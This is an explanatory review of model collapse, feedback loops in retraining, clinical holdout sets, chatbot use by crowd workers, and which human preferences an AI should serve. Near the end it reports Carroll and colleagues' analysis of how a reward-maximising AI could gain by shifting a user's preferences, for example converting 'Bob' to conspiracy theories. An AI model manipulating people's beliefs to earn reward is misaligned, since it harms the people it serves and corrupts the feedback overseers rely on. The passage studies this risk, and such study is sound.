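Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured the effect on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained the first version of each on Wikipedia passages, then gave it the first half of every passage and had it write the second half. They trained the next version on these continuations. They repeated this nine times and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

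| How the model picks its next word | GPT-2, first and last version | SmolLM2, first and last version |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to its probabilities | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |
| At random, but favouring likely words slightly | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| At random among the 50 likeliest words | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |
| Always the likeliest word | 29.3 → 82.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 |

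The damage depended heavily on how the models chose their words. SmolLM2 lost little when it sampled from its full range of probabilities, but favouring likely words even slightly made its text far more repetitive after ten versions. For GPT-2, full sampling was the worst of the random methods, and its text became increasingly incoherent. Estimates of how fast models collapse therefore don't carry over easily from one system to another.

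Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model trained on a mixture of human and generated data with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Drayson and colleagues instead compare it with a model trained on only the human part of the mixture. Suppose a developer has a million human documents and adds a million generated ones. The resulting model could be worse than one trained on two million human documents but better than one trained on the original million. Unless the developer can get more human text, the decision to add generated documents depends on the second comparison.

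### Replacing the archive or adding to it

In the best-known demonstration, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, models learned from their predecessors' output. That year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the human text and added each model's output to it, and found this greatly reduced the damage. Their result is a strong argument for keeping archives, because the original examples of rare content remain available in every round of training.

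Adding generated documents to an archive dilutes the human text in it. If the archive holds 1,000 human documents and every round adds 1,000 generated ones, the human share falls from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a set-up like this, in which the human share falls to about 15% by the sixth stage. The human documents are still there, but a developer that can train on only 1,000 documents will pick few of them.

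This may explain why Drayson and colleagues found hardly any benefit from mixing in output from several earlier models. They limited the amount of training data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on everything they had accumulated. A developer who keeps an archive therefore also has to make sure that enough of it gets into each training run.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a condition for how much human data is enough to limit bias. In each round, people label m new examples themselves, and a model labels another k, which then enter the next training set. Suppose each training run makes the model's labels at most δ more biased than its training data. If the model's bias settles at b above that of the human labels, the training data have a bias of b · k/(m + k), because only that share of the labels comes from models. Training adds at most δ, so

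b ≤ b · k/(m + k) + δ, which gives b ≤ δ · (m + k)/m

A δ of one percentage point can grow to at most two points if people and models supply equal numbers of new labels, and to at most ten if people supply only a tenth of them. These limits hold for any number of later rounds, so feedback doesn't necessarily grow without limit.

A model can have a large δ even if it is as accurate as possible. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. The most accurate rule is to label everyone a nurse, which adds 33 percentage points of bias. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but adds no bias. In their experiments with generated text, random sampling also kept toxicity and repetition much more stable than searching for the most probable sentence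 did. GPT-2's poor results with full sampling don't contradict this, because sampling preserves the original distribution only if the model has learned it well.

### When the archive is out of date

Hardt extends his analysis of retraining to language models. Let P* be the distribution of words that people would write next in a given context, and Pₜ the model's prediction in round t. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, then

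Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) · P* + λ · Pₜ

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and people by λ, the share of text that is generated. If half the text is generated, about a thousandth of the original gap remains after ten rounds. If 90% is generated, 35% remains. The gap still approaches zero if the share of human text shrinks slowly, such as 1/t in round t, but not if it shrinks as fast as 1/t².

The gap closes much more slowly if the developer never discards any data, because each model reproduces the text it learned from and so adds more text like the old data. Suppose the initial archive is the same size as each later batch, and every batch is 10% fresh human text and 90% model output. After ten rounds, 81% of the original gap remains, and reducing it to 10% would take more than ten billion rounds.

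That is good if the people in the archive wrote as people do today, because accumulation then preserves what the developer wants. But if P₀ comes from people in 2021 and P* describes people in 2026, the gap between them is the change in people over those five years. The developer would then keep training on old usage, much of it recycled through its own models. Accumulation reduces the loss of rare content, but it also slows adaptation to new users.

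Hardt's equations show no model collapse because they assume unlimited data and perfect training. In them, the model stays the same if λ is 1, whereas *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data. In practice, developers have to deal with both model collapse and the effect Hardt's equations describe.

The equations also assume that P* is fixed. If people's writing keeps moving by the same amount each round, the model stays 1/(1 − λ) rounds behind them, or ten rounds if 90% of the text is generated. If people pick up the model's habits, the result can be qualitatively different. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of the first model's texts and 1% of people's. Half of each training set comes from the latest model, and in every round people's usage moves a tenth of the way towards the model's and does not revert.

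| Round | Model uses the phrase | People use the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Limit | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The model ends up matching people perfectly, but people now use the phrase two and a half times as often as they did at the start. Comparing the model with new data would reveal no problem. Only the archive could show that people once used the phrase in 1% of their texts, though it couldn't prove that the model caused the rise.

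### The people in the experiments never change

The experiments on model collapse leave out the effect of earlier AI systems on the people who produce the data. Drayson and colleagues used the same Wikipedia passages in every round, and Taori and Hashimoto assume a fixed distribution of human labels. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, added fresh human posts in each round but took them all from existing collections. They acknowledge that people and models could influence each other if generated text changes how people behave.

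Their experiments do show that the kind of human data matters, as well as the amount. They divided posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia into 800 groups of similar texts. For each group, they ran two chains of 20 small language models, in which models generated an eighth or a quarter of the newly added text. They then compared the properties of the human texts with how much quality and variety the models' output had lost by the end of each chain.

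Models tended to lose more when the human texts used a wide range of words, and less when the texts were high-quality or covered a wide range of meanings. The results were fairly consistent across sources. But these are correlations between groups of texts, and another language model judged the quality, so they don't show that adding better texts to a given collection would prevent the loss.

When Kovač and colleagues trained models on all three sources together, the properties of one source were rarely related to changes in output in the style of another. Only three of the 21 statistically significant relationships were between different sources. If that holds for larger models, an archive of old encyclopedia articles would do little to preserve the variety of forum posts, and a developer would need pre-AI text from each kind of writing it wants its models to produce.

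*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* comes closer to describing a human source that changes. In its mathematical model, people accept an AI's default text when explaining what they want would take too much effort, and the next AI learns from the result. Variety can shrink each round even if every AI learns perfectly, without the training error that causes model collapse. If people can choose to work without AI, those with unusual tastes do so once its output becomes too uniform, which keeps some variety in the data. But the model holds everyone's tastes fixed, so it doesn't cover people whose unaided writing AI has changed.

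### Filtering out machine-written text

A developer can keep more new text if it is able to remove the part that machines wrote. Drayson and colleagues tested a gentler version of this, in which a detector estimates the probability q that a passage is machine-written, and the developer draws passages at random with weights proportional to

(1 − q)ᵇ

With b = 1, a passage with q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.9. With b = 2, it is 81 times as likely. After ten versions, perplexity was 1.5% to 25.7% lower than with training on the whole mixture, though most of the improvements were below 8%.

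When half of the mixture was human text, the weighted model did better than one trained on the human half alone. Some of the generated text may have been useful, in which case deleting all of it would not have been the best policy. But the weighted sample was also 50% larger than the whole mixture, and the extra training may explain part of the gain. Both models were tiny by current standards, and their output may be easier to detect than that of newer models.

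The same detector was about 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a developer used it to delete AI pages from a copy of the web where 24% of pages contain AI text, and it was 86% accurate on both human and AI pages. The share of AI pages would fall to about 5%, but the developer would also delete 14% of the human pages. Visokay and colleagues also count a page as containing AI text if a person wrote it and a model revised it, so even a perfect filter would delete AI-assisted work along with machine-written text.

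Pre-AI archives can also serve as a reference for screening whole collections of text, which avoids judging single documents. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures a collection's variety of words, its share of rare phrases and how much several small language models' estimates of its predictability differ. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of a pre-AI reference sample. The sample has to resemble the text being examined, because legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive.

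The score ranked collections well by how much generated text they contained. But when Myakala and colleagues trained models on such collections, they found no loss of accuracy that filtering could have repaired. Removing more text than was machine-written also risked making the models worse. Their experiments were small, so larger ones might show a benefit from filtering.

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for detectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training collection, for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps data-collecting programs in a maze of nonsense text. The search covered two of the Common Crawl copies behind FineWeb. Those copies contained 36 pages from one such maze, and one of the pages had made it into FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter had rated that page's meaningless sentences as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among more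 than 443 million documents is harmless, but fluent nonsense can evidently pass the filters.

How much a developer should filter may also depend on how much computing power it has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with a large enough model and enough training, an unfiltered collection of web text eventually gave better results than filtered versions of it. The collection dates from before 2023 and probably contained little AI text, so the result mainly shows that large models can tolerate ordinary low-quality text. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Neither result shows how much present-day chatbot text a large model can tolerate.

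### Labels and dates

A label that records where a text came from would be more reliable than a guess from its style. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output because they worried about training on their own translations. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that software can recognise, help a developer exclude its own system's output. But other companies' text may have no watermark or one that the developer can't read, and heavy editing can erase a watermark. Style-based detectors can't reliably tell whether a person wrote a text alone, used a model to revise it or published a model's text unchanged, but a fuller record could include this information.

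There is little direct evidence of how much watermarks or such labels improve later models. Drayson and colleagues' comparison with the human half of their mixture gives a rough idea, because it shows what a developer could achieve by using perfect labels to delete all generated text. It also suggests that labels may be more useful for weighting each kind of text than for deleting generated text.

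Including the date of each example lets a model train on old and new data together without treating them as the same. If the employer in the hiring example pools equal numbers of applications from 2021 and 2026, a model will learn that 58% of applicants with tailored letters do well. That is wrong for both years, since the correct figures are 70% for 2021 and 51% for 2026. A model that also receives the year can learn both figures, and it can still use all the applications to learn relations that have not changed, such as what an applicant's work history indicates.

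A developer could train a language model on documents labeled with their dates, then request text in the style of 2026 without losing what the model had learned from older writing. This is plausible, but its effect on models whose users have been changed by AI is largely unmeasured. The dates would have to record when people wrote the text, which the date of a web copy often doesn't. With dates alone, the model would also learn the style of 2026 as a mixture of human and chatbot writing. Separating the two would require a record of whether each document's author had used AI, and even that wouldn't show what the author had already picked up from it.

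## What new data should be collected, and from whom?

A developer first has to decide whether its model should describe people working without AI, people working with it, or both. Suppose a company sells a school both a writing tutor and a writing assistant. The tutor sets exercises, so it has to estimate what a pupil can do alone. It needs essays that pupils wrote without help, with teachers' marks and preferably the same pupils' results in later unaided exams. The assistant suggests text as the pupil works, so it needs records of assisted writing, including what the pupil asked for, what the assistant suggested and what the pupil kept.

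Each product would do badly if trained on the other's data. A tutor trained on assisted essays would credit pupils with punctuation that software had supplied, and skip the exercises they need. Essays from before AI would not be enough for the tutor, because today's pupils may write differently even without help. An assistant trained only on unaided essays would have no examples of suggestions that pupils reject. To find out whether using the assistant helps pupils write better on their own, the school would need both kinds of data from the same pupils.

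Medical risk scores involve the same choice. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues distinguish two risks for a patient with characteristics x at time t. One, fₜ(x), is the risk if the doctor has no score, and the other, gₜ(x), is the risk if the doctor has one and may act on it. They argue that a score should estimate fₜ(x), because doctors use it to decide whether a patient needs more than the usual care.

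But g is the right target for some purposes. Liley and colleagues point out that SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, can also help estimate future demand for care. Someone planning hospital beds needs to know how many people will be admitted while doctors keep using the score. One published number can't serve both purposes if doctors' responses to the score change admissions much.

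### How many people to leave out

To estimate f, a hospital needs recent patients whose doctors saw no score. It can create a holdout group by withholding the score for some patients while keeping every treatment available to them. It then trains the next version on that group alone and uses it for everyone else. A small group gives an inaccurate model, but each patient added to the group has to go without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

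ℓ(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average harm per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. Suppose that N is 100,000 and that we measure harm by the number of harmful events. Without a score, 3% of patients have a harmful event. With a score, the rate is 0.02 + 1/n, which approaches 2% as n grows.

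| Patients held out | Events among them | Events among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2,997 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2,079 | 2,109 |
| 3,162 | 95 | 1,967 | 2,062 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,809 | 2,109 |
| 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,001 | 2,501 |

The total is lowest at n = √(100,000 / 0.01) = 3,162. With 100 times as many patients, the best group would be only ten times as large, so its share of patients would fall from 3.2% to 0.3%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find this square-root growth whenever the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also advise erring toward a group that is too large. In the table, holding out about 2,200 patients too few raises the total as much as holding out about 6,800 too many.

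The method was applied to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has slight risks of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women most likely to benefit. The calculation assumed 400,000 pregnancies between updates, with aspirin given to the tenth of women at highest predicted risk. The best holdout group had 10,271 women, with 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia expected in the whole population. A more flexible method suggested a group of 13,313 women, with 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size makes little difference.

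The rates in the paper imply roughly 9,000 cases if no one had a score. They also imply about 15 to 30 more cases among the 10,271 women than if their doctors had used the score. These numbers show little more than the scale of the trade-off, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues lacked the original patient data and estimated the model's accuracy from synthetic data.

Their more general result is that the excess cost grows at least in proportion to the population if the model is never updated or is retrained on everyone. With a well-chosen holdout group and more frequent updates in larger populations, it grows only as the population size to the power 2/3, so the excess cost per person approaches zero. The proof assumes that risks change gradually and that the cost is proportional to the score's squared error. Real hospitals may meet these assumptions only roughly.

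Training only on patients who were scored but not treated is no substitute for collecting new data, because these patients tend to be low-risk. Detailed treatment records would help, but they seldom show how much the score influenced a decision the doctor might have made anyway.

Doctors can also carry the score's influence into the holdout group. If they see scores for 97% of their patients, they may learn what produces a high score and judge the other 3% in the same way. A hospital can reduce this by holding out whole clinics, so that no doctor works with both groups. But doctors who used the score last year may keep habits they formed while using it, so the holdout group would show how AI-influenced doctors work without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat such lasting changes as part of the ordinary drift in f. That is reasonable for predicting what today's doctors will do without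 a score, but not for estimating what they would have done had the score never existed.

### The ethical objection

Withholding a score for some patients seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to use whatever would help them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, explain why the usual defence of randomised trials doesn't apply. In a trial, doctors are supposed to be uncertain which treatment is better. If a score has been shown to work, the held-out patients lose its benefit, and if it doesn't work, there is no reason to use it on anyone. Patients may also assume that their doctor has a score when the hospital has withheld it.

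Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because retraining on everyone eventually gives the whole population an inaccurate score. Chislett and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, add that held-out patients can still receive any treatment and that their doctors can still assess them. But they accept that better scores for the population may not justify harm to an individual, and that every option violates some ethical principle.

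Whether to withhold a score from some people depends largely on what it predicts. Chislett and colleagues think a case can be made for a holdout group for SPARRA, which predicts admissions over a year. General practitioners weigh the score alongside much other information, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They reject a holdout group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, because a missed warning could be fatal and patients that ill cannot freely consent. But a score that prompts urgent treatment is also likely to distort its own future data the most. A hospital using one may have to rely on estimates of risk under each treatment, despite the data they require.

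Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on their data could be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole clinics at random gives everyone in a clinic the same care but creates differences between areas. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh study that introduced a risk score to general practices in random order. In such a study, the practices still waiting serve as a holdout group until every practice has the score, so nobody has to go without it permanently.

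### Hiding some predictions and recording the rest

A developer can also hide individual predictions at random without assigning anyone to a permanent group. The chance of hiding a prediction can depend on the patient's risk, as long as the developer records that chance. Suppose a clinic hides the score for 10% of its 9,000 low-risk patients and 1% of its 1,000 high-risk patients. In the training data, each hidden low-risk case counts 10 times and each hidden high-risk case 100 times, which restores the original proportions. The lower rate protects most high-risk patients, but it leaves only about ten of them to learn from, so the estimate of their risk will be poor.

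Randomly hiding a writing assistant for one paragraph in 20 shows how its users write without direct help, but not how they would write if they had never used it. For that, the developer would need a long-term holdout group of people who had gone without the assistant for months or years.

For all other data, the developer should record whether a person used AI, which model and version they used, and whether they saw its prediction. The version matters because successive models can influence people differently, as OpenAI's did with "delve". Whether someone saw the prediction matters because people with access to one may not look at it. For example, Scottish general practitioners can look up a SPARRA score but don't have to.

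Suppose a health service makes a score available for a random half of patients. Doctors open it for 30% of that half, and the rate of emergency admissions is 9.4%, compared with 10% in the other half. If the score has no effect unless a doctor opens it, the whole difference comes from that 30%, and the effect on those patients is

(10 − 9.4) / 0.30 = 2 percentage points

Comparing patients whose scores were opened with those whose scores weren't would mislead, because doctors probably open the scores of patients who worry them. The health service therefore needs both the random assignment and the record of who opened the scores. Neither would show how a doctor would have treated a particular patient without the score.

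### Looking for unusual people

A random sample of the people a model serves shows how common each habit is, but a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of them. To learn about rare preferences, a developer has to recruit more people who hold them than a random draw would supply. If it records each person's chance of selection, it can weight the responses to recover the true proportions. Convenient public sources are a poor substitute. WildChat, for example, contains conversations from unusually heavy chatbot users.

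The simulations in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* suggest that a little data from people with rare preferences could preserve more variety than a lot of data from typical people. They use the model described earlier, in which variety declines as each AI learns from what people accepted from the last one, but add fresh human data in each round. Each person's preference is a point on a line, with most people near the middle, and the variance of these preferences is 1. In one simulation, fresh data made up 1% of the training set and came from the most unusual 1% of people, whose preferences were more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the average. The variance of the AI's outputs settled at 0.57. In another, fresh data made up half of the training set but came from the most typical half of people, and the variance settled at only 0.05 because this data mostly repeated what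 the AI already produced.

It also seems worth collecting some unaided work from people with moderately unusual preferences. In the model, their AI-assisted work ends up furthest from what they want, because the default suits them poorly but explaining their preferences precisely is too much trouble. A developer that collected only AI-assisted work would therefore misjudge these people the most.

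This result is theoretical, and developers should not use the 1% as a recruitment target. Real people differ in many ways at once, and unusual text may come from a rare dialect, specialist knowledge or a spam program. The simulations also assume that the developer knows how unusual each person is. If unusual people lose the skills they need to work without AI, they will have to rely on it more. According to the paper, this would reduce the supply of varied data. Developers might therefore benefit from helping people keep those skills.

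### Annotators who use chatbots

Paying people for new data doesn't guarantee that they will produce it themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

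Shortly afterwards, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a similar site popular with researchers. A classifier flagged a third of the summaries as model-written. Without any information about pasting, it flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had pasted text and only 9% of the others. Even if that 9% were all false alarms, and workers who pasted were falsely flagged at the same rate, at least 27% of all workers would still have used a model.

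The researchers then tried to prevent workers from using language models, testing nine combinations of instructions and obstacles with 720 people. Directly asking workers not to use a language model lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 24.0%. Blocking copy and paste lowered it to 24.1%, and doing both lowered it to 15.8%. A vaguer request for a summary in the worker's own words had no clear effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 with strong signs of chatbot use admitted to it.

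Preventing model use also had drawbacks. When the researchers told workers not to use a model, the workers' summaries kept fewer of the important keywords, even among summaries that looked human-written. Blocking copy and paste removed one of the best clues to who had used a chatbot. The summaries flagged as machine-written contained more keywords than the others but were more alike. A company that only wants good summaries might prefer them, but they would be useless for the original task, which was to study how people lose information when they summarise.

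These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so other tasks may have had lower rates of chatbot use. Current tools can also get round some of the obstacles. For example, the 2023 experiment showed some workers the abstract as an image to make it harder to copy, but chatbots can now read images. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 survey respondents, cites earlier estimates from 5% to 35%. It recorded what respondents typed and where they clicked, after telling them so, and paid everyone even if their answers looked machine-written. Keystroke records can show that someone composed an answer in stages, but not that the ideas were their own.

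Some answers may involve no human work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study that lacked protection against bots and received what its researchers called an "alarming rate" of apparently automated answers. Some participants, by contrast, use a chatbot only to translate the instructions or correct their English, which may leave their opinions unchanged.

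*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect text from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 93% had expected it, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. Only five of the 44 used automated detectors.

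Excluding suspect answers can change who is in the sample. In the Prolific experiment, the likelihood of using a model fell by about 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, and people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were more likely to use one. Deleting the answers of people who used a model would therefore leave a sample that was somewhat older and less familiar with AI. Labeling suspect answers instead of deleting them avoids this problem, but the labels are only as reliable as the evidence for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* considers voluntary disclosure and open permission to use AI the clearest basis for deciding what to do with an answer.

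A company with two school products, an assistant and a tutor, could let annotators for the assistant use chatbots and pay them to save the whole exchange. For the tutor, it would probably have to supervise annotators while they write essays, and pay them enough for the extra time. It would then know that the essays were unaided, but not whether years of chatbot use had changed how the annotators wrote.

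### Earlier or later preferences?

Developers also collect preferences, for example by asking people which of two answers they like better, and train models to satisfy them. If AI has changed those preferences, new data may record them accurately and still be questionable to train on. Suppose a woman preferred her own plain style when she first tried a writing assistant. After two years of its suggestions, she prefers its more polished style and finds her old letters clumsy. It is unclear whether the next version should write the way she wanted then or the way she wants now.

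Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this question mathematically. A reward function R gives a score for how good an action is in a particular situation. They let the score depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change over time. For a fixed θ, the total reward over H steps is

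Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where aₜ is the AI's action and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the situations before and after it. The difficulty is choosing which θ should judge each step. They compare eight options.

| What the AI should satisfy | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
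| Initial preferences | The AI gains nothing directly from changing them | People can get stuck with old views or goals |
| Preferences as they would have developed without the AI | People can still change in their own way | The AI can't help them to change for the better |
| Preferences at each moment, with the AI barred from changing how they develop | It prevents influence | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
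| Present preferences, looking only one step ahead | The AI can't plan a gradual change | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | The target is clear | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences, by acting only if none would favour inaction | No version of the person loses | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

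One of their examples concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100, because he still judges it by his original preferences. It also changes his mind, so each later one scores +100. Over H steps, the total is 100 · (H − 2), which is positive for more than two steps. An AI that satisfies Bob's preferences at each moment will therefore convert him, and one that satisfies his final preferences would do so even with only one step.

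Following his initial preferences would protect him, but that approach doesn't work for everyone. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Initial preferences would also be a bad guide for someone who started out believing conspiracy theories and later had doubts.

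The mathematics can't show which changes are acceptable. If Bob had disliked exercise and come to enjoy it, the same numbers could fit a change most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious, and they doubt a single correct rule exists. Their examples are simple and assume the AI already knows everyone's preferences, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues still hope developers can find acceptable compromises, since people help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences.

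The data a developer needs depends on which preferences it wants to measure. To measure initial preferences, it needs answers from before people used the system. To measure final preferences, it has to ask the same people again later. To estimate how preferences would have developed without the system, it needs a holdout group of people who don't use it. Collecting new ratings at regular intervals would not reveal the system's influence, because people whose preferences have changed may sincerely confirm the new ones.

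For the woman with the writing assistant, a cautious developer could start with what she wanted both before and after she began using it, such as correct spelling. Where her preferences changed, the developer could show her a letter in each style and let her choose. Her choice deserves considerable weight, since people are entitled to change their minds, but it is weaker evidence of what is good for her if the assistant caused the change and the developer profits from it. The developer can take that into account only if it recorded her preferences before she started using the assistant.
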